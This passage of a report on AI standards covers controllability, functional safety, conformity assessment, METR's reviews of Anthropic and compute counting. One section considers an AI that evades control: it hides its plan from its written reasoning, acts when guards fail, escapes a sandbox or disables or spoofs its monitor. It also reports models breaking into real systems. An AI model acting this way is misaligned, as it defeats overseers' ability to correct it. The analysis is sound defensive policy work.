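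The operator also has to deal with what the agent did before it stopped. TS 8200 defines a "transaction" as a set of operations with several properties, including atomicity, which means that either all of the operations happen or none do. If the agent moves each account as a transaction, every account will be in exactly one of the two databases when the agent stops. Otherwise, the operator could find an account in both databases or in neither. The operator can't unsend any emails the agent has already sent to customers about the move.

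In a good test, the tester would therefore stop the agent at random moments, including halfway through an account, and then inspect both databases. The tester would also measure all three delays and repeat the test with a broken network connection.

### Human oversight

TS 8200 describes controllability as a technical prerequisite for human oversight. ISO/IEC 42105 builds on it with guidance on how people should monitor and control AI systems. The draft entered its enquiry vote on 24 November 2025, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, and the German public could comment on the text until 16 February 2026. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a final draft.

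ISO/IEC 42105 offers only guidance, but EN 18229-3, a European draft on the same subject, also contains requirements, according to *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, a notice about the draft from the British standards body BSI.

Some of what lawmakers want from oversight is difficult to test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act should understand what a system can and cannot do, override it when necessary and be able to halt it in a safe state. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an AI system's output too much.

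A stop button is easy to test. To test for automation bias, an inspector might put 50 wrong outputs among 1,000 and count how many the overseer catches. The result would depend on the overseer's training and workload, and on how obvious the errors were, so a developer could not run the test once for all its customers.

### AI in safety equipment

Functional safety, an older branch of engineering, deals with equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm. For example, a sensor and valve that shut off a boiler's burner when the pressure gets too high together perform a "safety function". The basic standard is IEC 61508. Under its approach, engineers first try to make a machine inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, and finally warn users about the remaining dangers. Functional safety belongs to the second step.

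"Harm" here means physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. This clearly includes a robot hitting a worker, but probably not an agent mixing up customers' addresses.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on using AI in this field. Mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and some forbid it, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the identical Indian edition. The report covers three ways to use AI, which a factory robot can illustrate:

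- **AI inside a safety function:** an AI camera recognises a worker near the robot's arm and stops the arm.
- **A conventional safety function guarding an AI system:** AI moves the arm, but a simple light beam cuts the power when anything crosses it.
- **AI used to design a safety function:** engineers use AI to help write or test the light beam's software.

The light beam is the easiest of these to justify, because engineers can test it with established methods however the AI behaves. But it will stop the arm for a stray box as well as for a person, which could be expensive in a busy factory. A camera that can tell the difference would avoid these stoppages, but somebody would have to show that it never mistakes a person for a box.

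TR 5469 gives an example of how to classify such uses by the AI's role.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system while it operates |
| B | Used only to develop the safety-related system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards, while Class II needs additional methods. When the report came out in 2024, there were no known methods that would reduce the risk of Class III technology enough. Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III, although the ordinary software libraries they run on can be in Class I. A large language model that directly controlled a safety function would probably be in Class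 III.

At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes because the AI is sealed off, for example in a sandbox (a restricted software environment). Level D also allows a model to keep learning while in use. At the other levels, a model has to finish learning before use, since its behaviour could otherwise change after engineers have tested it.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. SC 42 and an IEC committee are following it with a three-part technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Part 1 sets requirements for the same three uses and is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's *Functional safety and AI systems Part 1*. ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. The scope published by ISO/IEC also includes, in general terms, how security threats can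 affect an AI system's safety.

The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*). In September 2025, the committee expected to ballot drafts of the series within a year and publish the series within three years (ISO/IEC, *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan*, 2025). The committee may later turn the series into an International Standard.

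### Why safety integrity levels are hard to apply

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates. SIL 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour.

Suppose a developer wants to show by testing alone that an AI component meets this limit. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of getting through $T$ hours without one is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To support a rate below $\lambda$ with 95% confidence, the test has to be so long that a component failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

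$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For SIL 3 this comes to about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years for one system.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 |
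| SIL 4 | $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 |

If the component failed once during the test, the SIL 3 figure would rise to about 47 million hours. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, that the test resembles real use, that testers notice every dangerous failure and that nobody changes the component.

The usual reply is to run many copies at once, since ten thousand copies would accumulate 30 million hours in 125 days. This works well for parts that wear out, because they fail at different times. Copies of an AI model all have the same weaknesses, so if none of them encounters a particular rare situation, testers will learn almost nothing from 30 million hours of routine work about how the model would handle it. The developer might also replace the model before the 125 days were up, and testing would have to start again.

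Engineers do not rely on running time alone for ordinary software either. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so IEC 61508 calls for stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels. Reviewers can, for example, compare a program with its specification. TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification written in advance as a problem for AI, because a trained model's behaviour comes largely from data.

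An argument from the system's architecture is more promising. Suppose the AI moves the robot's arm dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours, and the light beam fails to stop it less than once in 1,000 times. If the two failures are independent, the combined rate is below

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour}.$$

The developer could support the first figure with 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten robots could complete in 125 days, and the second with about 3,000 successful stops in a row. Two separate results at 95% confidence guarantee only about 90% confidence in both together, so the tests would have to be somewhat longer to reach 95% for both.

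The independence assumption also needs checking. If factory dust can block both the AI's camera and the light beam, they may fail at the same time, and the multiplication will give a figure that is much too low.

### The AI testing series

SC 42's testing series, ISO/IEC 42119, could make such tests more consistent. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), which is already available, contains requirements and guidance on applying an established series of software testing standards to AI. Under it, testers use the system's risks to choose suitable techniques.

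Part 3 covers verification and validation, including simulation and formal methods (mathematical proofs about what a system will do). ISO/IEC (2025) recorded in October that the first final draft had gone back to the committee. A second version reached the approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 3*.

The two parts most relevant to advanced AI are at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 7*, registered as a project in April 2025, will give guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming. ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI — Part 8* will cover systems that answer written prompts with text. It treats safety as part of quality, and a working group has prepared a draft. In its business plan, SC 42 put a standard on testing systems that keep learning at least five years away.

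### When a system does not cooperate

All these methods work best when an AI system's failures are accidents. A system that worked against its controller could wait until the guard was out of order before doing something dangerous. In the robot example, the light beam might then give no protection, and the combined failure rate could be a thousand times higher than calculated.

Such a system could also fail TS 8200's first condition, that a controller can observe its state. People mainly observe a language model agent through its actions and its written reasoning. Neither would be reliable if the agent were trying to mislead them, because it could leave its real plan out of the reasoning and take harmful actions that look like routine work.

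Level D in TR 5469 has a similar weakness, because a sandbox can be the reason for treating the AI as harmless to a safety function. Engineers would have to test the sandbox against deliberate escape attempts by the AI as well as accidental failures.

An agent could also weaken its monitoring without any hostile aim. For example, the agent moving customer accounts might switch off the monitoring program because the program slows it down. If the company relied on the agent's own reports, it might not find out.

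TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. This definition does not fit well when an agent has weakened its monitoring. The agent may still obey a stop command, so it would not count as out of control, but the operator might have no reason to give the command.

The rule to treat uncertain states as unsafe is more useful here. A company could apply it by automatically stopping an agent whenever the monitoring signal disappears. This would stop an agent that had switched off the monitor, whatever its reason, but not one that had caused the monitor to keep reporting no problems.

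TS 8200 is still a good basis for a contract when an AI system makes mistakes without hiding them, as many do, including crop-sorting machines and warehouse robots. A buyer could ask the supplier to list the system's states, name the people who can stop it, give the longest acceptable delay for each step, and demonstrate what the system leaves behind when it stops. The supplier would have to add the numbers that TS 8200 omits.

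If an AI could resist its controls, the controls should be out of its reach. The light beam cuts the robot's power without relying on the AI, and a company can cancel an agent's server access from a separate machine the agent cannot use. A developer that lets agents manage its training runs should likewise protect its compute records, with a meter that writes to a log the agents cannot change.

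## How auditors and certifiers check conformity

A compute log that AI agents cannot change is good evidence only if someone outside the company checks that it is accurate and complete. For most ISO/IEC standards, that person works for a private certification body that the company chooses and pays.

### The chain of checking

ISO/IEC calls a full set of checking rules a scheme. According to *Fundamentals of and guidelines for conformity assessment schemes* (2025), the draft of a new edition of ISO/IEC 17067, a scheme describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements it has to meet and sets out how to check that it meets them. The scheme owner, which can be a government, a trade association, a non-governmental organisation or a certification body, writes and maintains these rules.

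| Who | What they do | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes the rules | Sometimes a regulator or accreditation body |
| Accreditation body | Confirms that certification bodies are competent | Accreditation bodies from other countries |
| Certification body | Issues, suspends and withdraws certificates | The accreditation body |
| Auditor | Examines the organisation's records and interviews its staff | A colleague who took no part in the audit |
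| Audited organisation | Meets the requirements and keeps evidence | The auditor |

Accreditation bodies assess one another and agree to recognise each other's work, so a buyer in Germany can rely on a certificate from Japan. They examine a certifier's procedures and watch some of its audits, but they don't normally repeat the audits themselves. This is a reasonable way to find incompetent certifiers, but it is much less likely to reveal that a competent one was too lenient with an important client.

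### One certification from start to finish

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems. They would apply to the certification of Larkfield, the fictitious developer that got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shortly before a large training run.

Larkfield applies in November and describes its activities, sites and staff numbers. The certification body checks that it has suitable auditors and works out how long they will need. In stage 1, in January, the auditors read Larkfield's documents and decide whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, the March visit, they interview staff and sample records.

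A minor nonconformity, such as missing evidence of two engineers' competence, requires a plan to correct it. A major one blocks the certificate until the auditors have verified the correction. If they can't do so within six months, they must repeat stage 2. After the audit, someone who did not take part in it decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once each calendar year for a shorter surveillance audit, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. Larkfield's training run starts in April and, after the managers extend it to 200 days, ends in October or November. The auditors might not return until the following March. Larkfield has to report major changes to its management system, but a longer training run probably isn't one. The certification body can audit at short notice if somebody complains.

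If Larkfield refused a surveillance audit, or failed seriously or persistently to meet the standard, the certification body would suspend the certificate, usually for no more than six months, and Larkfield would have to stop advertising it. If Larkfield still did not fix the problem, the certification body would withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope, for example to the coding assistant alone. Larkfield could appeal to people who had no part in the original decision. It could continue training throughout, unless a law or contract required it to hold the certificate.

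### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to management systems for anything from waste to information security. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifying AI management systems. Its final draft, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), sets general requirements for technical competence, then covers how a certification body determines the specific expertise it needs. An auditor who understands recruitment software, for example, may know very little about a cluster of 60,000 chips. Auditors have to demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and outside technical experts can help them.

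The standard has a compulsory annex on audit time and another with worked examples. Without such rules, certification bodies could compete by offering shorter audits. The 2015 edition of the equivalent standard for information security, ISO/IEC 27006, starts from about 15 auditor-days for an organisation with 276 to 425 people. If Larkfield had 400 staff and the figure for AI were similar, three auditors would have about a week. That would be enough time to sample its risk assessments but not to reconstruct a training run.

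ISO/IEC 42006 also has a clause on conflicts of interest, which adds to the rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Under those rules, a certification body cannot sell advice on management systems, and a person who has advised a client must wait two years before auditing it. Neither standard stops the client from choosing and paying its certifier.

### Certifying a product or service

A body certifying Larkfield's coding assistant itself would work under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifiers of products, processes and services.

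| | Management system | Product or service |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Object | How Larkfield manages AI | The coding assistant |
| Main evidence | Records and interviews | Tests, inspections and design reviews |
| Example of a failure | Nobody reassessed the risks after a major change | The assistant ignores a stop command |

CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, prefer the product standard when an independent body assesses high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act (*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, 2024).

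ISO/IEC describes several types of product certification, which differ mainly in what happens after the first test. In type 1a, the certifier tests one or more samples and does no surveillance afterwards. Later types add checks on samples from the factory, the market or both. Type 6 is for services and processes, and combines regular assessments of the service with audits of the management system.

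Type 6 seems better than type 1a for Larkfield's assistant, because Larkfield runs it on its own servers and can alter it at any time. Type 1a would suit a model that never changed. The certifier could also borrow market sampling from the other types by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating its tests without telling Larkfield. This would make it harder for Larkfield to show examiners a better-behaved version than customers get. If the tests found a fault, Larkfield could correct the hosted service for everyone at once, whereas customers may already own faulty physical goods by the time market sampling finds them.

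### Deciding what counts as the system

ISO/IEC 42007, the guide to designing conformity assessment schemes for AI, applies the general advice in ISO/IEC 17067 to AI systems. The 2024 draft advises scheme owners to identify an AI system's intended use, components, inputs and outputs, and the stages of its life that the scheme covers. They then choose the requirements, the checking methods and the people competent to use those methods. The certificate should identify the system and the requirements it met. It can also list unintended uses and the date of the next check.

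The draft lists 25 properties that a scheme might cover, including accuracy, controllability and truthfulness. Some experts commented that evaluating them all would take far too long. The drafters replied that a scheme owner would choose only a few, and that a property would probably be removed from the list if nobody could find a way to measure it.

The experts also disagreed about "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for the AI system with one for its developer's management system. Supporters thought this gave the strongest basis for trust. Critics would concentrate on the AI system, because a company sets its own objectives under ISO/IEC 42001. Others said many product schemes already examined management systems and did not need a new label. The ISO/IEC enquiry draft is 24 pages long, more than a third shorter than the 2024 one.

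A scheme also needs a consistent way to describe the AI system. Certifiers' descriptions currently vary in structure and detail, which makes their results hard to compare. The ISO/IEC proposal *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (NP 26741) would specify the minimum contents of a description, including the system's boundaries, purpose and operating context, but would not set checking procedures. Voting on the proposal closed on 16 July 2026.

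Larkfield's coding assistant shows why the boundaries are difficult. The certifier tests a particular model with particular instructions, filters and tools. Afterwards, several people can change what it tested:

- Larkfield can retrain the model or rewrite its instructions.
- A customer can train it further on the customer's own code.
- Another customer can give it access to live servers, where a mistake does far more damage than in the test environment.
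- An outside supplier can change a search tool that the assistant uses.

In the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007, the drafters wrote "Not sure how to tackle this" under the heading for updates and patches. The revised ISO/IEC 17067 advises schemes to state how much an object can change before it needs another assessment. If a scheme required a full three-week assessment after every change, and Larkfield updated the assistant weekly, the current version would never have a certificate. If the scheme required another assessment only for a new model, the certificate could stay valid after Larkfield removed an important filter.

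A sensible scheme would record the model's permitted tools and access rights, along with a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model file. Small changes would trigger a short set of automated tests, while a new model or access to live servers would require a full assessment. Customers who used unlisted tools would lose the benefit of the certificate.

Even a precise description of the released product leaves out earlier versions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally. Many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo is moving into this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. A certifier who sees only the final version cannot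 know what an earlier one did inside the company.

### What happens when companies pay their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain factories to have their pollution measured by private auditors, whom they chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state regulator to place about half of 473 factories in a reformed system for two years.

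Under the reforms, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This was modest compared with the differences between factories, but the dirtiest ones made most of the reductions. The trial tested the reforms mainly as a package, so it is hard to tell which one mattered most.

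An auditor's decision can be described with a simple model. Suppose a false pass is worth $g$ to the auditor in future business, and exposure would cost $L$. If another team repeats the audit with probability $q$ and would detect a false pass with probability $d$, honesty pays when

$$q \times d \times L > g.$$

If $g$ is $200,000 and $L$ is $4 million, repeating just over 5% of audits is enough when a second team would detect every false pass. If the second team would detect only one in ten, the scheme has to repeat more than half of audits.

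The lesson about incentives applies to AI, because developers also choose and pay their certifiers. Large certification bodies may have more reputation to lose than a small engineering firm, but they also want to keep their clients. ISO/IEC 17067 already provides for repeat checks, which it calls "scheme integrity". The scheme owner can examine a certifier's work in detail and keep its plans for doing so confidential.

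The measurements carry over less well to AI. A second engineer can put another probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second auditor could check a compute log in much the same way, so $d$ could be high. It would be much lower for a claim that a model has no hidden aims, because there is no agreed way to measure them. There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories in Gujarat. Random assignment would do little if only two or three firms were competent to audit these developers, and the developers would have to trust every firm in the pool with their secrets.

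### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reviews METR gives its own judgement instead of checking against a standard, so they are not certifications, but they show how much an outside reviewer's access matters.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It claims that serious misalignment which affects a model's behaviour generally, and which Anthropic has not discovered, is "very unlikely". METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was published on 20 October and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic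 could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

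With this access, a reviewer can judge whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion, but not whether the company has left out something important, perhaps by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, and noticed them only in August while collecting material for METR.

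Random sampling would probably have missed this case. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If each of the four cases took up one transcript, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of seeing any of them. An auditor would do better to ask how the company searched and whether its list of transcripts was complete.

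METR had deeper access for its reviews of a different risk, that AI will automate AI research.

| Review | What METR saw | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal report | The risk was probably low, but the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, May 2026 | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low |
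| Automated research, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The third row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (May 2026), which covers Anthropic's February report. Deeper access let METR question a specific judgement Anthropic had made about its own models, which is more useful to a regulator than a general comment on the quality of an argument.

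The public could check less of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions hid little that mattered to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out earlier in the year and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

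Anthropic announced new terms for METR's work on 15 October, too late to apply to the misalignment review. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can still require some redactions but can no longer veto publication.

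*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to decline the audit. The complaint about authority is more serious, and it also applies to ordinary certification, because Larkfield could dismiss its certifier too. Only a law could give an auditor a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

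Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because developers do not yet make standardised claims about loss of control and researchers have no settled way to test them. This is right for a claim that loss of control is "very unlikely", which gives an auditor no number and no test. But auditors can already check factual claims, such as whether a company logged a training run, searched all its transcripts or reported an incident on time.

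### Secrets and security clearance

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping evidence confidential: malicious people could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive. It lists compute among its examples of sensitive information, so an auditor of compute permits would be asking for details that developers prefer to keep private.

Under ISO/IEC 27006, the certifier asks before an audit which records the client cannot show. If it cannot audit properly without them, the audit does not go ahead until the client arranges access. ISO/IEC 42006 also has a clause on access to a client's documents. The certifier may therefore see more than METR did in its October review, but the public normally sees only a certificate. A better scheme would require a short public report that states what the auditors examined, what they could not see and whether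 those gaps affected their decision.

Some records might also be classified, for example if a developer works for the military or its security measures protect against foreign spies. Auditors would then need a security clearance to see them. Governments usually give clearances only to their own citizens, so a competent, accredited auditor from another country could be denied access. This would undermine the mutual recognition that international certification depends on.

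Governments have partly solved this problem for security products tested under ISO/IEC 15408, known as the Common Criteria. Laboratories in one country test a product and other member countries accept the certificate, but only up to a modest level of scrutiny, and a member can refuse on national security grounds. Under a similar arrangement for AI, national auditors with security clearances could examine the secret records, while foreign auditors could check the method and repeat it on unclassified records. Rival governments might not accept the result, since they would still have to trust the other side's auditors.

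### The shortage of auditors

Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and other developers will need evaluators too. Anthropic and other companies have promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to other organisations. It wants evaluators who understand frontier models, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. Many people with the right knowledge work for AI developers, used to work for them or have friends who do.

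Part of the remedy is to use experts sparingly. An ordinary auditor can check whether records are complete, who approved a decision and whether staff followed the company's rules. A technical expert can join for the few days when the team examines the training system. Government AI institutes could lend staff, who would have to wait before auditing a former employer. A levy on developers could pay for auditor training and the audits, which would also bring the system closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

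Repeatable tests would also help, because once specialists have written a test and its pass mark, less specialised staff can run it at many companies. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said such tests matter alongside access and expertise, according to EconoTimes.

AI could do some of the reading. ISO/IEC 17067 allows automated tools in conformity assessment, but a person or organisation remains responsible for their use. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler search had flagged, more than any team of auditors could have read. However, Claude was examining the conduct of other Claude models and might share their blind spots. An outside auditor could run a different developer's model over the same transcripts and have people read a sample of the cases where the two models disagreed.

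## How to count the compute that a permit covers

An auditor can check a compute log only if there is an agreed way to count compute. Developers usually estimate training compute from either the model or the hardware by multiplying a few numbers. Deciding which operations to include in the total is harder.

### Counting from the model

Most large language models are transformers, which process text in small pieces called tokens, using adjustable numbers called parameters. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token. Training starts with a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, followed by a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, so the total compute $C$ is roughly

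$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A token counts again each time the developer reuses it.

Suppose that Larkfield, the fictitious developer, trained the model behind its existing coding assistant with 700 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 8.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}.$$

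The formula ignores some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which increases with the length of the text. This rarely matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, applied the formula to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 6% less than a detailed calculation.

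### Counting from the hardware

The other method is the earlier formula of chips × speed × time, with each chip's actual speed split into its peak speed $H$ and its average utilisation $U$. For $N$ chips and a training time of $L$ seconds,

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L.$$

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, not the share of time they are switched on. If Larkfield used 20,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, the time needed to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP would be

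$$L = \frac{10^{26}}{20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 1.25 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds},$$

or about 145 days. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models at between 20% and 60%, because chips have to wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish. The same run would take 289 days at 20% and 96 days at 60%. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore be wrong by a factor of three.

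If Larkfield trained for 145 days, the hardware method would give $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, 19% more than the model method. Most of the difference could come from recomputation, in which chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The rest might be minor operations that the formula leaves out and work lost when chips failed.

In 23 comparisons of the two methods, the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, which for Larkfield is $9.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The mean would reduce random errors, but if one figure includes recomputation and the other does not, it does not measure a well-defined quantity.

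An inspector can check the hardware estimate and the model estimate against each other if the two are independent. Developers often calculate utilisation from the tokens processed per second and the model's size. A hardware estimate that uses this figure just repeats the model estimate, so the inspector would need utilisation measured on the chips themselves.

### Choices that change the total

The most detailed official rules for counting compute are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the EU's AI Act on them. Under these rules, developers of the most powerful models should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count less in some cases.

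| Type of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in different number formats | Count all equally | Count all equally |
| Parameters that a sparse model leaves idle | Gives a formula only for dense models | Leave out |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
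| Fine-tuning before release | Count | Count, but small items need no detailed tracking |
| Training the "teacher" in distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training models that a developer later merges | Add together | Count any shared base once, then add the rest |

**Number format.** Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs close to $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A developer that switched to 8-bit numbers could therefore use up its permit in about half the time. If it still calculated its total from the 16-bit peak speed, it would report about half the operations it performed.

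Erben and colleagues make an odd exception for models with one-bit parameters. They suggest replacing the 6 in the formula with as little as 0.16, which would reduce Larkfield's total to about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. They derive the 0.16 from energy savings, but using less energy per operation does not reduce the number of operations.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters, uses 100 billion for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, while counting all of them gives $2.4 \times 10^{26}$, twenty times as much. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform.

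In **reinforcement learning**, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and the attempts can take far more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, used about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP to choose each move and only $10^{11}$ to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both. The European Commission's general rule seems to require this too, but the Commission leaves out the training of reward models, which score the attempts.

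**Synthetic data and distillation.** If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because it may be impossible to tell that a model wrote the data. Distillation trains a smaller student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. A student could acquire much of the ability of a teacher trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP while its own compute total stayed far lower.

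**Merged models.** If a developer trains ten models with $10^{25}$ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model, the European Commission's rule adds up all ten, giving $10^{26}$ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, or $10^{25}$ FLOP, although they accept that developers could exploit this method to hide compute.

**Changes by another company.** Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Other criteria apply if the original figure is unavailable, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Three companies could each add 30% of the original amount, nearly doubling the total, without any exceeding the threshold.

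A model's compute total should be the same whether it is trained at one site or two, but each site's operator sees only its own share. If two firms train the same model, one of them has to collect both sets of records. A standard would need to make a named party responsible for the total and require the firm that trains the model first to hand over its compute figures with the model.

### How two honest developers could disagree

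A hypothetical competitor carries out the same project as Larkfield. Each company generates 10 trillion tokens of private synthetic data with a model as large as the final one, and keeps only some of it for training. In reinforcement learning, each company's model generates 15 trillion tokens of attempts and trains on one trillion of them. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter.

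Larkfield reports the calculations that directly changed the final model's parameters, while its competitor reports every calculation its chips did for the project. The table is in units of $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Work | Larkfield's count | European Commission's cumulative count | Competitor's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| Recomputation and other extra work in that run | 0 | 0 | 16 |
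| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning: attempts | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning: training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Abandoned runs | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| **Total** | **88** | **123** | **160** |

The competitor's total is about 80% higher. Under a permit for $10^{26}$ FLOP (100 in these units), Larkfield would appear to have complied and its competitor would have exceeded the limit by 60%. Larkfield could cite the European Commission's guidelines, which use the same narrower definition as Larkfield for less powerful models.

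The competitor's count has a practical advantage for permits because an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a run was really abandoned. Erben and colleagues also prefer hardware measurement for regulation, since it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But safety tests would also use up the allowance unless the developer ran them on separate machines. A standard could require developers to report each line of the table separately, so governments with different rules could calculate their own totals from the same records.

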